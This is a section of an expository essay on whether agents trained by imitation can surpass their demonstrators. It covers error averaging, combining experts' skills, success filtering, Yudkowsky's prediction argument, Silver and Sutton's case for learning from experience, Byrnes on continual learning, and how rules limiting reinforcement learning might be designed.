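Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the stronger players' mistakes. In common positions, higher-rated players' moves varied less. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes scattered blunders, but the gap between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated player involves more than scattered blunders. This explanation fits the finding that both weaker models ended up at about the same level. The researchers also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert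 couldn't.

Averaging could help a great deal on long tasks. A person who makes an error that ruins the task on 1% of steps completes a 200-step task 13% of the time. A model that avoided nine out of ten of those errors by always taking the most common action would complete it 82% of the time.

The proofs assume unlimited data covering every situation, but good recordings of long tasks are scarce if one error ruins the rest of the run, as in the experiment by Sriraman and colleagues. Chess players keep trying to win after a blunder, so a large archive of games contains many good moves from bad positions. Averaging over recordings of agent work helps only if the demonstrators also carry on sensibly after their mistakes.

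### Combining the skills of several demonstrators

Experts tend to write more about what they know, so a model can learn law mostly from lawyers and cryptography mostly from cryptographers. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each get 90% of questions right in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% on an even mixture. If each wrote 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduced the text exactly would score 86%, without any change in temperature. The proof above does not apply here because the two experts no longer contribute equally in every situation.

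Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, proved that a model can beat two such experts, a and b, by reproducing their text only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

where r is an expert's average score on question x and g is the share of the text on x that the expert wrote. In other words, experts have to write more on the questions they answer better.

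The researchers then trained small language models on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew a fifth of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model averaged across the experts and answered over 80% of questions correctly. When experts shared misconceptions but wrote mainly about what they knew, a model could approach perfect accuracy even if each expert knew 1% of the facts.

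Combining knowledge within a single answer was much harder. To name the capital of the country where someone was born, for example, a model might need one expert's knowledge of the birthplace and another's knowledge of capitals. On such questions, which no single expert could answer, the model was 34% accurate, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as giving a common answer. Writing out the intermediate fact raised accuracy to over 60%, because each step then needed only one expert's knowledge.

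An agent on a long task could benefit more from combining its demonstrators' skills than a model answering single questions, because it already works in steps. Suppose a project has five stages, each in a different specialty, and each specialist succeeds 95% of the time at their own stage and 50% of the time at the others. A specialist working alone would finish the project 6% of the time, while an agent that matched the right specialist at each stage would finish it 77% of the time. But the agent would be continuing from work that mixes several people's styles, which may not resemble any demonstration. Abreu and colleagues don't test this in their experiments, and they note that their framework also leaves out the discovery of new skills.

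### Keeping what worked

A developer who discards failed runs changes the behavior that the model copies. Let q(a) be the chance that the demonstrator eventually succeeds after taking action a. Among the successful runs, the share with action a is

$$\frac{\pi^\star(a\mid s)\,q(a)}{\sum_b \pi^\star(b\mid s)\,q(b)}$$

A programmer who uses two approaches equally often, one that works 80% of the time and another that works 20% of the time, succeeds in half of all runs. The better approach accounts for 80% of those successes, so a copy trained only on those successes succeeds 68% of the time. Training again on the copy's own successes raises this to 76%, and further rounds bring it closer to 80%. The rate can't exceed 80%, because filtering only changes how often the copy uses each existing approach.

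The same filter discards far more data when tasks are long. If a project requires ten such choices and every part has to work, the programmer completes it in about one run out of 1,000, and the copy in about one out of 50. The copy succeeds about 20 times as often, but the developer had to throw away 99.9% of the recordings to train it. This may partly explain why filtering for success has made little difference to weaker bug-fixing agents.

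*Evolutionary Selective Imitation* (2020) uses selection in place of a demonstrator. Its agent starts with random behavior and repeatedly imitates samples from the best trajectories it has found so far, so all its skill comes from trial and error even though the training step is still imitation.

Developers can also rank demonstrations without knowing which ones succeeded. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) explains that most imitation methods can't outperform the demonstrator, because they either copy it directly or look for a reward that makes its behavior seem nearly optimal. The paper's method, D-REX, adds noise to a copied policy, assumes that noisier runs are worse, and infers a reward from that ranking. Although D-REX is described as imitation learning, it then uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on the inferred reward.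 The agent beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated robot and Atari tasks.

Selection can also take place after training. A model that solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds is 96%. A demonstrator could also try 30 times, but a model can do so much more easily. The gain depends on a reliable checker. If the checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 69% of the time when p is 0.1, but only 17% of the time when p is 0.01. Attempts on the same task tend to fail together, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results suggested. More attempts don't help with a task that the model never solves, and they may do harm if failed attempts have lasting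 effects.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that predicting human text can require abilities beyond those of humans. He gave the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first must factor it to predict the rest, which nobody can do for large numbers.

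Other text poses milder forms of the same problem. Scientists report an experimental result after seeing it, but a model has to predict it from the description of the experiment. To predict someone's mistakes, a model may need to understand both the subject and how that person misunderstands it. Further improvement therefore still lowers the log loss after a model has matched the people who wrote the text.

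Critics of the post mostly accept this conclusion but question how far it applies to real models. Training rewards a model for factoring huge numbers, yet no model will learn to do this from the answers alone. A model with limited capacity may gain more by learning to reason the way people do than by learning to predict their random choices.

An agent that acts on perfect predictions of a mediocre programmer will work like a mediocre programmer. Any understanding it has beyond the programmer's goes into predicting the programmer's mistakes. To benefit from that understanding, a developer would have to use the model differently, for example by asking it to predict the results of several plans and then choosing the best one. The model would need to know how the world responds to actions. Web text contains a lot of this knowledge, but the usual fine-tuning for agents leaves out the computer's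 replies, the part of a recording that no demonstrator wrote.

### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) agree that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They expect developers to run out of human data good enough to improve a strong agent. They add that new theorems and technologies lie outside what people already know.

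They also argue that a model trained on human reasoning inherits its errors. A model trained on the ideas of 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have explained it in Newtonian terms. People moved past these ideas by running experiments. Inherited errors like these are the shared-mistake case in the table above, where averaging makes things worse.

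Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with software checking them. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is good evidence that practice adds a lot to demonstrations when a program can check the results. It doesn't show how far a model could get without further training, given the same demonstrations, a checker and many attempts.

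Many developers already combine imitation and reinforcement learning. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei says imitation is useful for getting a model to succeed at least some of the time, but that the model should then learn only from its own attempts because its strengths differ from people's. Silver has since gone further with his company Ineffable Intelligence, which uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining or human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. If that works, it will show that AI can do without demonstrations, but it won't establish the limits of agents trained on them.

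The best reply to Silver and Sutton is that an imitator can run experiments too. Recordings of scientists show how to test an idea and revise it when the test fails. An agent that copied this procedure would see results that aren't in any human data, and could reach conclusions its demonstrators never reached.

Silver and Sutton might not count this as a counterexample. In a footnote, they define reinforcement learning as any trial-and-error learning toward a goal, including adaptation within a model's context while its weights stay fixed. By that definition, a cloned coding agent that reads a failed test and tries another fix is doing reinforcement learning. Their claim that agents need experience is therefore compatible with an agent trained only by imitation. Such an agent can learn from experience during a task, but it loses what it learned once the text it learned from is no longer in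 its context.

### Whether imitation can teach a model to keep learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this loss is a fundamental limit. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he uses "continual learning" to mean building up new concepts over years, as people do in a new career, not just keeping track of new facts.

In Byrnes's main example, a transformer learns from recordings of a program that starts by playing an Atari game at random and improves over a million steps of reinforcement learning. Developers then fix the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes predicts that it won't keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies the program never showed. The program learned by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes while its own weights stay fixed. Byrnes thinks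 no practical transformer can work out the program's learning method and run it, though an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could.

One objection in the discussion of the post is that a language model could work out a new concept, write notes explaining it in its context, and build on them later. Byrnes answers with another thought experiment, in which developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data and then put a textbook on the subject in its context. Byrnes expects that the model couldn't extend the ideas in the book, because each sentence relies on concepts it doesn't have, and that its own notes would be just as unintelligible to it. The critic replies that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself. Nobody in the discussion has run the experiment.

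Another commenter attributed the problem to the transformer, not to imitation. In a single pass, a transformer can perform only about as many successive learning steps as it has layers, however much text is in its context. The same limit applies to a transformer trained by reinforcement learning once its weights are fixed. So even if Byrnes is right about fixed weights, reinforcement learning offers no advantage here unless it continues while the agent is in use.

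There is little evidence on this question. Some researchers have trained transformers on recordings of other programs learning and reported that the transformers learned to learn. Byrnes objects that they may only have learned the strategies in the recordings. A clearer test would cut off the recordings before the program had finished improving and check whether the transformer went on to do better. One reader reported a small success of this kind with a different type of network. It imitated an algorithm for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps and kept learning until step 100, though this task is far simpler than inventing a field of mathematics.

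Developers could also keep changing the weights without rewards, for instance by regularly fine-tuning a model to predict its own notes and new documents. To a regulator, the model would still appear to be trained only by prediction. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than people commonly assume. Byrnes would credit such learning to the software that updates the weights rather than to imitation, and doubts that a closed group of language models could acquire new concepts this way.

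The disagreement matters less for tasks that take hours. Byrnes thinks that someone who had read as much code as a language model could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. If so, imitation-only agents would mainly struggle with work that requires months or years of building on ideas that aren't in their training data.

### What this means for rules about training

The 2024 proposal by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues targets long-term planning agents. A simpler rule would allow imitation and forbid reinforcement learning on agent tasks. That rule's effect on capability would depend largely on which demonstrators developers could use.

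If developers could copy stronger models trained by reinforcement learning, they might lose little, since RepoHorizen came fairly close to its teacher on bug fixing and building whole projects. But someone not bound by the rule would have to keep training better teachers. If the rule also excluded such teachers, developers would have to copy people and models trained by imitation. An agent could still surpass any one person by averaging and combining skills, though nobody has measured by how much on long tasks.

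The rule would also have to specify when developers may select demonstrations by success. Banning all use of outcomes would prevent them from discarding failed demonstrations, but placing no limits on selection would let them repeatedly train a model on its own successes. Regulators could let developers filter only runs by people or other models. A developer could get around this by training a fresh copy on each previous copy's successes, so the rule would need to cover the whole series of models.

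Even a strict rule about training would not cover a model that learned only by prediction but runs inside software that compares plans by their predicted results. The proposal by Cohen and colleagues, which is about planning, seems better suited to that case.
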